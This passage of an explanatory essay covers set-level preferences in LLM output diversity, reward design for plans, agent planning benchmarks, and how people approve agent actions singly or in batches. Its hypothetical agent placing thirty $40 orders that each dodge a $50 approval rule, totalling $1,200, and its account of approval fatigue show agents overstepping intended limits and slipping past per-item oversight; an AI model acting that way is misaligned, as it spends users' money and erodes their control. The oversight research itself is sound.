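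| *Forty Shades of Blue* | Distance in meaning from the most similar other answer |

Lanchantin and colleagues write that their method lets "the user" select the measure, but this user is whoever trains the model. The person who later asks the model for shop names cannot select the measure.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) is unusually explicit about which differences it rewards. It rewards variety in genre, style, tone and named entities such as the main characters, and it aims for each type of genre, style and tone to appear equally often. This is a reasonable default for someone who wants to see the range of possible stories. But a parent who wants eight bedtime stories may prefer eight gentle ones with different heroes, and that batch would lose credit for its uniform tone. In DD-PREF's terms, the designers have set a desired diversity for each feature for every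 user.

It is also uncertain whether the measures match people's judgments. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody has validated a measure of variety in meaning at the scale of current studies. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 4, how much the two poems, stories or jokes in a pair differed. Jokes from separate requests averaged 1.83, and jokes from a request for five at once averaged 2.93. When the request also asked for each joke's probability, the method the paper proposes, the average was 3.01. But Zhang and colleagues did not ask the raters which set of jokes they would rather have.

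For jokes, then, asking for a list produced most of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. The gains for poems and stories were larger, so asking for probabilities may help with some kinds of writing.

Users can also set the amount of variety themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' method, a user can request answers that each have a probability below some limit, such as 10 percent, and a lower limit produces more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings, such as asking for a poet known for startling images, and all of them increased the measured diversity. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise reliably. The researchers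 did not test whether the answers remained as good.

All these instructions call for more variety without specifying which feature should vary, so an assistant would still have to ask the shop owner, "More puns, or other kinds of name?" It could also ask whether she minds other shops getting the same suggestion. She can't see what the model tells other owners, but she may have a strong opinion about sharing a name with the shop across the road.

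## Plans that are judged as a whole

Unlike the ten shop names in a batch, the steps of a plan usually have to come in a particular order. In *reinforcement learning*, a common way to train a program to act over many steps, the program receives a number called a *reward* after each step and learns to choose steps that make the total as large as possible. Many systems give later rewards less weight, but they still add them up. This is the same additive assumption as before, applied to steps instead of songs.

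### Two museums in six slots

Suppose Maya has three days in a city, with one activity each morning and one each afternoon. She rates a museum at 0.9 and a walk at 0.7, but she wants exactly two museums, because by the third she stops taking anything in. There are 64 ways to fill the six slots with museums and walks. Fifteen of them have exactly two museums, and she likes all fifteen equally.

If the reward depends only on the activity, each extra museum changes the total by the same amount. With Maya's ratings that amount is 0.2, so the program plans six museums. It would plan none if a walk earned more than a museum, and all 64 plans would tie if the two earned the same, so no pair of ratings makes two museums the single best choice.

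The reward could also depend on the slot. Suppose a museum earns 1 on the first and second mornings, a walk earns 1 in the other four slots, and everything else earns 0. The best plan now has two museums, but the other fourteen ways of ordering the same visits and walks get lower totals, even though Maya likes them just as much. This matters if the museums are closed on the second morning. Moving that visit to the afternoon gives a total of 4 and dropping it gives 5, so the program drops it and Maya sees only one museum.

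Changing the numbers for the slots can't fix this. All fifteen plans rank above the rest only if replacing a walk with a second museum in a one-museum plan raises the total, whichever slot it goes in. A museum must therefore score higher than a walk in every slot, so adding a third museum raises the total too.

The program lacks a count of the museums so far. The *state* is the information about the current situation that the program and its reward can use. If the state includes the count, the reward can be 0.9 for each of the first two museums and zero for any after that.

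| Museums in the plan | Total without a count | Total with a count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4.6 | **4.6** |
| 3 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 6 | **5.4** | 1.8 |

All fifteen orders now get 4.6, and the program can move a museum visit to another slot without losing anything.

### Tasks that no step reward can express

A reward that depends only on the current state and step, and not on how the program got there, is called a *Markov* reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express. They considered three ways to define a task:

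- a set of acceptable policies, where a *policy* is a rule that fixes what to do in each state;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of *trajectories*, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and which may also leave some pairs unranked.

Abel and colleagues proved that each of these kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environments. The theorem doesn't imply that most tasks are like this. They also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a given task in a known, finite environment, or reports that none exists.

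Two of their examples are preferences about whole sets, though they don't use that term. In one, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any of the four directions will do. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward can rank those four policies above all others. The castle builder who wanted matching blocks in any color had the same kind of preference.

The other example is a wish for variety. An agent with two states and two actions must use each action in exactly one state. A trip with two slots shows why rewards that add up across slots can't express this wish. "Museum, then walk" and "walk, then museum" together contain the same four combinations of slot and activity as "museum, then museum" and "walk, then walk". The two mixed plans therefore have the same combined reward as the two unmixed plans, so they can't both score higher than both unmixed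 plans.

To see whether such cases are rare, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. The share of sets that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The tasks were artificial, so the result doesn't show how often Markov rewards fail to express what people want. But this failure seems more likely for a person who would accept many different plans, as Maya would, than for someone who wants one particular plan.

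### Putting the history back

The main reply is that the trouble lies in the state, not in the use of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show that a suitable reward always exists if it may depend on everything that has happened so far. They assume that the person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, which guarantee a value *u* for every history. The reward for a step is then

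u(history with the step added) − u(history so far)

This is the step's marginal value. Added up over a whole plan, these rewards give the value of the plan, whatever interactions it contains.

A Markov reward is enough only if, roughly, adding the same step to the start of two plans also never reverses which one the person prefers. Maya's wish breaks this rule. She prefers two museums to a museum and a walk, but if both plans start with an additional museum, she prefers the one with the walk.

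Bowling and colleagues say that the two-action example breaks the same rule, and that Abel and others later resolved it with a simple method for constructing a richer state. Bowling and colleagues are less troubled by another of the 2021 counterexamples, which concerns what an agent would do in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state lead to identical outcomes, so on their account there is no reason to prefer one over the other.

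The drawback of a reward based on the full history is the memory it needs. Before filling a slot in Maya's trip, the program could face any of 63 histories. With thirty slots, there would be over a billion, too many for a program to learn by trial and error what to do in each one.

A count requires far fewer situations because it only has to distinguish none, one, and two or more. That gives 15 situations for six slots and 87 for thirty, compared with 6 and 30 without a count. But the number multiplies as Maya adds wishes. If she also wants the program to keep the same three-way count for each of five cuisines and to track a budget of $2,000 in steps of $10, each slot could have as many as 3 × 243 × 201 = 146,529 situations.

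*Reward machines* are one way to write down only the memory a task needs. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must find equipment, then platinum or gold, and then reach a market. The machine moves to a new internal state at each stage and gives a reward only at the market. Maya's machine would have three states, one for each value of the count. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that, for a wish like the one in the two-slot trip, reward machines can rank the two mixed policies above the two unmixed ones, while Markov rewards cannot.

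### Finding out what to count

All of this helps only if someone knows what to track. A program that counts museums can satisfy Maya, but it won't help a traveler who dislikes two uphill walks in a row. If the program tracked everything, it would have to deal with the billion histories again.

A program can sometimes learn from experience what to track. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. If the robot's state records only current requests and deliveries, the same delivery earns a reward on some occasions and not on others. The paper's algorithms collect records of what happened, learn a small state machine that accounts for the difference, and add that machine's state to the robot's own. A robot can bring coffee many times in a simulation, but Maya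 might take two trips a year, so a program learning this way would send her to many museums before it learned to count them.

Asking is faster, provided the program asks about the right thing. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that works out its own questions. It looks through example requests for features on which the possible actions differ, asks about those the conversation hasn't settled, and turns the answers into written rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." On a set of ambiguous kitchen and household requests, CLIPR chose the action the user preferred 83.3 percent of the time, compared with 64.0 percent for open-ended questioning in the style of GATE, the interview method described earlier. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR also outperformed the methods it was compared with,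 and participants found it less effort than giving continual feedback.

CLIPR looks for features of a single action, such as a drink's temperature or sweetness. The number of museums in a trip isn't a feature of any one museum, so comparing one museum with one walk would not lead the program to ask about it. CLIPR could store a rule like "no more than two museums" if a user volunteered it, but the agent would still have to keep count to follow the rule. The tests don't show whether it would do so, because they scored each decision separately.

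A planning program could compare whole plans instead. It might draft several trips, find that they contain between one and five museums, and ask Maya how many would be too many. From that one answer, the program would learn both to count museums and how many to allow.

### Comparing whole trips

Another approach is to show people two complete plans and ask which they prefer, as the program did with Dana's lists. The answers can reflect anything about a plan, including its order. But the model that learns from the answers may not be able to represent the preferences behind them.

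The usual model gives each step a reward, adds the rewards up to get totals R₁ and R₂ for the two plans, and sets the probability that the person picks the first plan to

exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose Maya compares a plan of two museums and four walks with a plan of six museums several times, and with a plan of six walks equally often. She always picks the mixed plan. If each activity earns the same reward whatever else is in the plan, her choice over six museums implies that walks earn more than museums, and her choice over six walks implies the opposite. The best fit is a compromise in which a museum earns about 0.21 less than a walk. This model predicts that she will pick the mixed plan over six museums 70 percent of the time, but over six walks only 40 percent of the time. The plan with the highest predicted reward therefore has no museums.

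More comparisons of the same kind would only increase the program's confidence in this result. If Maya had instead compared two museums with one, and two with three, the evidence would have canceled out and all 64 plans would have tied. Unlike Dana's ratings of single songs, Maya's choices do reflect her wish, but the model can't represent it. If the state included the museum count, the model could easily fit the same answers by assigning the first two museums more value than walks and later ones less.

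*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) treats everything written so far as the state of a conversation, so a model that reads the whole history doesn't need a hand-designed counter to track it. The agent completes two whole conversations, and the only feedback is which one is preferred. It would be simpler to treat each turn as a separate problem and compare two replies, but comparing whole conversations lets a reply that seems unhelpful at the time, such as a question, get credit for a better result later. The agent therefore has to learn to plan ahead rather than make each turn look as good as possible. The method works directly from preferences, without assuming that the value of a conversation is the sum of separate rewards for its turns.

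Even with access to the history, a model may pick out the wrong part of it. If the two-museum plans Maya preferred also happened to start late each morning, the model might learn that she likes to sleep in. A choice between two trips also gives the program only one piece of information to guide as many as twelve choices of activity. To learn quickly from whole plans, a program probably needs pairs that differ in only one respect, such as the same trip with two museums and with three.

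### Nearly right plans

Planning tests for language models give some idea of how well current agents handle wishes about a whole trip. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers travel and shopping. In its travel tasks, an agent looks up trains, hotels, restaurants and sights in a database and produces a schedule of up to seven days, timed to the minute. Some requirements concern a single choice, such as a three-star hotel with a washing machine, while others concern the whole plan, such as the budget, travel times and avoiding repetition.

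Coupons can make the best choice for one item in a shopping cart depend on the other items. Suppose a shop takes 100 yuan off orders of at least 1,000. If a cart costs 980 yuan, replacing one item with a version that costs 30 yuan more brings the final price down to 910. An agent that looks for the cheapest version of each item will miss this saving.

Zhang and colleagues score travel plans on eight general areas, including opening hours, correct costs and variety of activities. A plan earns an eighth of a point for each area without errors. They also check whether it meets all of the user's personal requests. The table compares the best model in their original tests with the one that leads the updated leaderboard from Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team behind the benchmark.

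| Travel plans | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the eight general areas | 88.5% | 86.1% |
| Plans that met every personal request | 83.3% | 80.3% |
| Plans with no errors at all | 35.0% | 61.5% |

Opus did slightly worse on both partial scores but produced far more plans that a traveler could use without changes, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer plans. The last row matters most to a traveler, and the first two rows don't predict it.

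Agents get high partial scores but produce few correct plans, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that agents struggle to combine correct steps into a coherent whole. The scores alone are weak evidence for this. If GPT-5.2 had made its mistakes independently, with the same error rate in each of the eight areas, about 31 percent of its plans would have had no errors. That is close to the actual figure, so an agent could get this score without being any worse at whole-plan requirements than at others. The eight areas also mix the two kinds of requirement, so the table doesn't show how well agents did on each kind.

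In a more direct analysis of errors, the researchers examined 80 failed travel plans and 60 failed shopping carts from an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. Problems with the plan as a whole were the most common, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. They included overlapping activities, poor combinations of items and coupons, and the same type of restaurant or sight several times in one trip. The agent also had trouble with single choices, especially in travel. It failed to notice an unstated limit on one, such as a flight with only two seats left for a party of four, 86 times in travel and 21 times in shopping.

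A requirement on the whole plan, such as a budget, can be hard to turn into requirements on its parts. *TravelPlanner*, an earlier test, has 13 requirements, including a budget and a ban on repetition, and a plan passes only if it meets them all. According to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), the budget caused 45 percent of the failures of a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. Dividing the budget equally among the days may leave too little to pay for the flights, because the days of departure and return typically use 40 to 50 percent of the total.

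Newer models don't necessarily solve this by themselves. *TravelEval* (2026) found only marginal gains from GPT-4o to GPT-5, although agents that could call tools were better at staying within budget and did so in over half of their plans.

Changing an agent's instructions and tools can improve its plans considerably. In *HGM-Dual*, Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026) kept their agent's language model fixed and had another program repeatedly edit everything around it. After each round, the editing program received information on which requirements the plans had most often broken and what earlier edits had achieved. On DeepPlanning, the share of travel plans with no errors rose from 25.0 to 64.4 percent, and the share of correct shopping carts rose from 50.8 to 66.7 percent. An editing method without this guidance reached only 30.4 percent in travel and made no difference in shopping.

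These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Paul and colleagues tuned the agent on 60 tasks and tested it on 120, and DeepPlanning has only 120 shopping tasks, so the shopping test must have included those used for tuning. The search also had the agent write 4,000 plans, each of which a program could check automatically, but no program exists that can check whether Maya will be tired of museums by Sunday.

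Even DeepPlanning's check for variety reflects its designers' view of a good trip. A plan with noodles at every meal would score lower, including when that is what the traveler came for. The check tests whether an agent can avoid repetition without testing whether it can find out if the traveler minds it.

### Agents that can talk to the traveler

In DeepPlanning, the agent gets all the requests in one message and can't ask the user anything. In TravelPlanner, the agent also gets everything at the start. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) argues that many travel tests don't combine real users' requests with conversations that could bring out unstated preferences, so their scores may not reflect how agents perform in practice.

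In the 281 tasks of *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), an agent plans a visit to an American national park through conversation with a user played by GPT-5. The user has fixed requirements, such as a maximum price, and a goal, such as the lowest total cost or the most items from a wish list. Some users give all their requirements at once, and others reveal them over several messages. In the hardest tasks, the agent has to find a day with a hiking permit available and arrange the hotel and flights around it, so a hotel that is ideal by itself is useless if its dates don't fit the permit.

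The leading commercial models met all the fixed requirements in 70 to 90 percent of tasks, but their plans ranked among the best possible ones in only 20 to 60 percent, mainly because they didn't look at enough options before settling on an acceptable plan. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write code to search more systematically, it found a plan in the top tenth of the acceptable ones in 66 percent of tasks, up from 57 percent. This approach is similar to handing the search to a solver after a dialogue, except that the agent writes the search itself.

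These scores measure search more than the ability to handle preferences about whole sets. Total cost and the number of wishes a plan fulfills are both sums. The parts of a trip affect one another through dates and limits, but no user in COMPASS wants a balance between museums and walks, or values a third museum less than the first.

COMPASS also provides some evidence about when an agent should ask. Agents did worse in conversations where the user took more turns to reveal all the requirements. Qin and colleagues conclude that late information is a persistent problem for current models. Part of the effect could come from the number of requirements, since having more of them makes the task harder and may also mean the user needs more turns to state them. It made no significant difference when a suspicious user told the agent to check its work but gave no new information. So if an agent's first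 plan has too many museums, the user probably needs to say so rather than just ask "Are you sure?"

A pleasant conversation doesn't guarantee a good plan either. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) tests agents that plan a trip for several people with different wishes. A language model acting as judge gave GPT-5.1 the second-highest score for the quality of its process, 85.2 percent, but GPT-5.1 ranked only fifth on how well the result served the group. No model produced valid plans more than about 12 percent of the time, and no model scored above 55 percent for fairness to the group's members. Fairness is another property of the whole plan. One morning at an art museum isn't unfair to a friend who hates art, but three such mornings with nothing for her in between would be.

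The simulated users in COMPASS know what they want from the start, even when they are slow to reveal it. A real traveler may not think of limiting museums until she sees four in a draft itinerary. An agent could show Maya a rough outline before it books anything and ask what she would change about the trip as a whole. If she says "fewer museums", it should ask how many she wants before it changes any hotels or trains.

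## Approving an agent's actions one at a time or together

Once Maya has settled on a trip, an agent can start booking it. Many agents ask for permission before each action, and the person answers yes or no. Each answer is item-level feedback, so it doesn't show whether the person wants the agent's actions so far as a whole.

### Thirty orders and thirty refusals

Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to order supplies for her opening. She plans to spend about $500, but the only rule she gives is that orders over $50 need her approval. The agent places 30 orders of $40 each. None of them needs her approval, but together they cost $1,200.

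A stricter limit on each order would not help. To keep thirty orders within $500, the limit would have to be about $16, which would block even the twelve $40 orders she can afford. The thirteenth order looks just like the first but takes the total from $480 to $520, so the agent has to keep a running total, as with the museums in Maya's trip.

Asking the owner to approve every order would not solve the problem either, unless the prompt showed that total. She would see thirty requests that were each reasonable on their own, and people who decide one thing at a time often overlook the combined effect of their choices, which is called narrow bracketing.

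Harmful patterns don't always involve money. Suppose Maya lets an agent decline meetings when something more urgent comes up. In one month it declines thirty, each for a good reason. Three of these were the only meetings one client had requested, so that client couldn't meet with Maya at all. A cap on total refusals would probably not prevent this, because three is a small part of thirty. The agent would have to compare the number of meetings each client requested with the number it declined.

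### How closely people read permission prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are probably harmless. A plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to ask for changes.

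Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Still, the decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

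Smaller studies by other researchers found similar habits. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8 percent reviewed changes step by step, and 42.1 percent sometimes read less of the agent's reasoning or skipped it.

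The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise finds that most prompts in commercial products show one raw command on a single line, which leaves no room for a total.

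An agent that treated these approvals as a record of what people want would conclude that they like almost everything it does.

### Five ways to judge the whole

| Form of approval | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A plan approved beforehand | Totals, gaps and poor balance that are visible in the plan | Anything that changes once the agent starts |
| Standing limits | Any total or count the person thought to limit | Wishes that nobody turned into a limit |
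| A summary before the batch takes effect | Totals, repetition and gaps, if the summary reports them | One harmful action inside a large group |
| Review of a sample | Faults that many of the actions share | A bad total, or a pattern across a few actions |
| Review afterwards, with undo | Problems that show only in the results | Harm that undoing the action doesn't repair |

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how developers combine setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results.

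### Approving the plan

A plan would show the shop owner all thirty orders before she had spent anything. It also lets people add preferences they left out of the request. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that drafts a plan, lets the user edit it and asks for approval before actions that are hard to reverse. Twelve people tried it for an hour on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Seven often edited the plan first, usually to add their own preferences.

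In a separate test, help from simulated users who had extra information about the task raised the share of tasks completed from 30.3 to 51.9 percent. The tasks were factual questions with one right answer, so the test doesn't show how well a plan brings out preferences.

People may also approve a bad plan because it reads well. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions during execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six original plans had flaws.

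In the groups that could not edit plans, 79 to 97 percent of people trusted each flawed plan and 81 to 97 percent trusted each good one, so people trusted flawed plans almost as often as good ones. Some flaws were easy to miss, such as a plan that put two currency transactions in a single step when the agent could carry out only one action per step. Nobody in the groups without editing got the correct result on that task, compared with 10 to 13 percent of people in the groups with editing. On average, though, edits slightly lowered the quality of the plans, mainly because people changed plans that were already good.

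Approving a plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes when carrying it out. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The result was right for 6 percent of participants who could change nothing, compared with 23 percent of those who could correct the agent's actions but not its plan.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so its error rates are weak evidence of how often current agents err. The researchers assigned the tasks and their correct answers, so the study tested whether people notice mistakes but not whether reading a plan helps them realize what they want.

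### Limits, summaries and samples

A standing limit of $500 would stop the shop owner's agent after twelve orders, at $480. But the limit doesn't control how the agent divides the money. If all twelve orders were for decorations, she would have only $20 left for bags and receipt paper. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a softer version, in which a program requests human review when a quantity such as cost builds up over a whole run. The owner could then decide how to spend what remains.

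A summary can show the total and the balance before anything takes effect. A shopping cart, for example, lists every item with a total before the buyer pays. Six of the twelve people who tried Magentic-UI thought it unnecessary to approve each item the agent added to a cart, while four wanted to approve actions such as payment.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence on summaries. In its main example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed e-mails to this auditor, so only the file's history shows the problem. Eighty volunteers, twenty for each version of the approval screen, each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

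| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

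Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect lowered bad approvals by an estimated further 7.9 points, but the 95 percent interval ran from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so it may have made no difference. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the last two screens. The first two screens also left out the user's instructions. People reviewing their own agents would have written those instructions, so 55 percent may be too high for them.

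Checking a sample takes less time, but the user can miss what matters about the whole set. If the shop owner looked at five of her thirty orders, she would see five sensible $40 purchases. She could estimate the total only if she also knew how many orders there were and that the rest cost about the same. Maya would have more trouble, because a random five of her thirty declined meetings would include two or more with the neglected client only about 6 percent of the time, and one declined meeting with that client would look like an ordinary scheduling conflict.

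### Undoing things afterwards

Reviewing afterwards helps because people can see what they got. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports, from three user studies, that people's standards for a correct result were subjective and changed as they went. The shop owner may not know she wanted variety until the boxes arrive.

But people can miss a problem even when they have a full record of the agent's steps. Participants in the same research missed small errors with large effects when they read a list of steps with summaries in between. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) is about choices the user never sees, such as an assumption the agent made because the request was incomplete. A useful report would put those assumptions next to the totals. Maya's report might begin, "I assumed that internal deadlines come before client calls."

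Even when every action is reversible, undoing a batch can require the user to make another choice about a whole set. To get back under $500, the shop owner has to return 18 of her 30 orders. No single order is the mistake, and she could choose the twelve to keep in more than 86 million ways, so she would probably need the agent to propose a balanced set. A correction can also depend on someone else, as when Maya can accept a fourth invitation only if her client sends one.

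### When there is too much to review

The case for batch approval is strongest when nobody has time to judge each item separately. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues usually review one at a time.

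Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment in review fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer wrote as many reviews with comments as before but gave about twice as many approvals without comment. The share of pull requests that received automated review grew from about 19 to 84 percent.

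The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the missing reviews may not have been catching much. But that share doesn't measure whether thousands of individually acceptable changes have together made the code harder to maintain, and the researchers say their measures don't capture maintainability. The study also covers a single company, where developers chose when to start using AI, so other companies may see a different pattern.

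Batch approval takes less attention and can show a total that single prompts leave out. At 16.3 seconds each, thirty ordinary prompts would take the shop owner about eight minutes without showing her the $1,200 total. But a user who sees only a summary of the batch can miss a harmful item. For example, an assistant might propose to delete forty e-mails, described as "old messages, mostly newsletters", when one contains the only copy of a lease. The user could notice it by reading each subject line, but not from the description alone.

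Anthropic's experiment suggests that many people would also miss the lease after clicking through dozens of prompts. None of these studies had people approve the same actions both one at a time and together, so they can't show which method lets more harm through.

The assistant can reduce the risk by grouping only the routine actions. It could ask, "Delete these 39 newsletters?" and then ask separately about the message with the lease. This works only if the assistant recognizes that the lease message is an exception. The person also needs a way to approve part of a batch, or she will have to reject all 40 deletions to save one message. Even with single actions, four people in the Magentic-UI study wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting.

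### What to ask before a batch begins

A short conversation at the start can supply the limits that the agent should track and the groups that its summary should show. For the shop owner's orders and Maya's calendar, the agent might ask:

- **Caps:** "How much may I spend in total, including delivery?"
- **Balance:** "What do you need some of, even if money runs short?"
- **Repetition:** "Is there anyone whose meetings I shouldn't decline twice?"
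- **When to come back:** "Should I check with you after a certain amount, or only if something looks unusual?"

Several people in the Magentic-UI study wanted more clarifying questions when a request was vague, and one gave budget as an example. Two preferred to get several questions at once rather than be interrupted repeatedly.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for returning to the user partway through a task. In the study, 48 people supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. When the agent paused for checks along the way, people finished 13.54 percent faster on average than with one check at the end, and 81 percent preferred the pauses. The researchers timed the checks to limit the work lost to errors, so the results don't show when people are most likely to notice that a set is unbalanced.

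The shop owner might tell her agent to stop and report when it has spent about half of her $500. After six orders, it reports that it has spent $240 on five orders of decorations and one of bags. She tells it to buy no more decorations and to get receipt paper next. If it had waited until the end to report, it would have stayed within her budget but might have had only $20 left for the paper.
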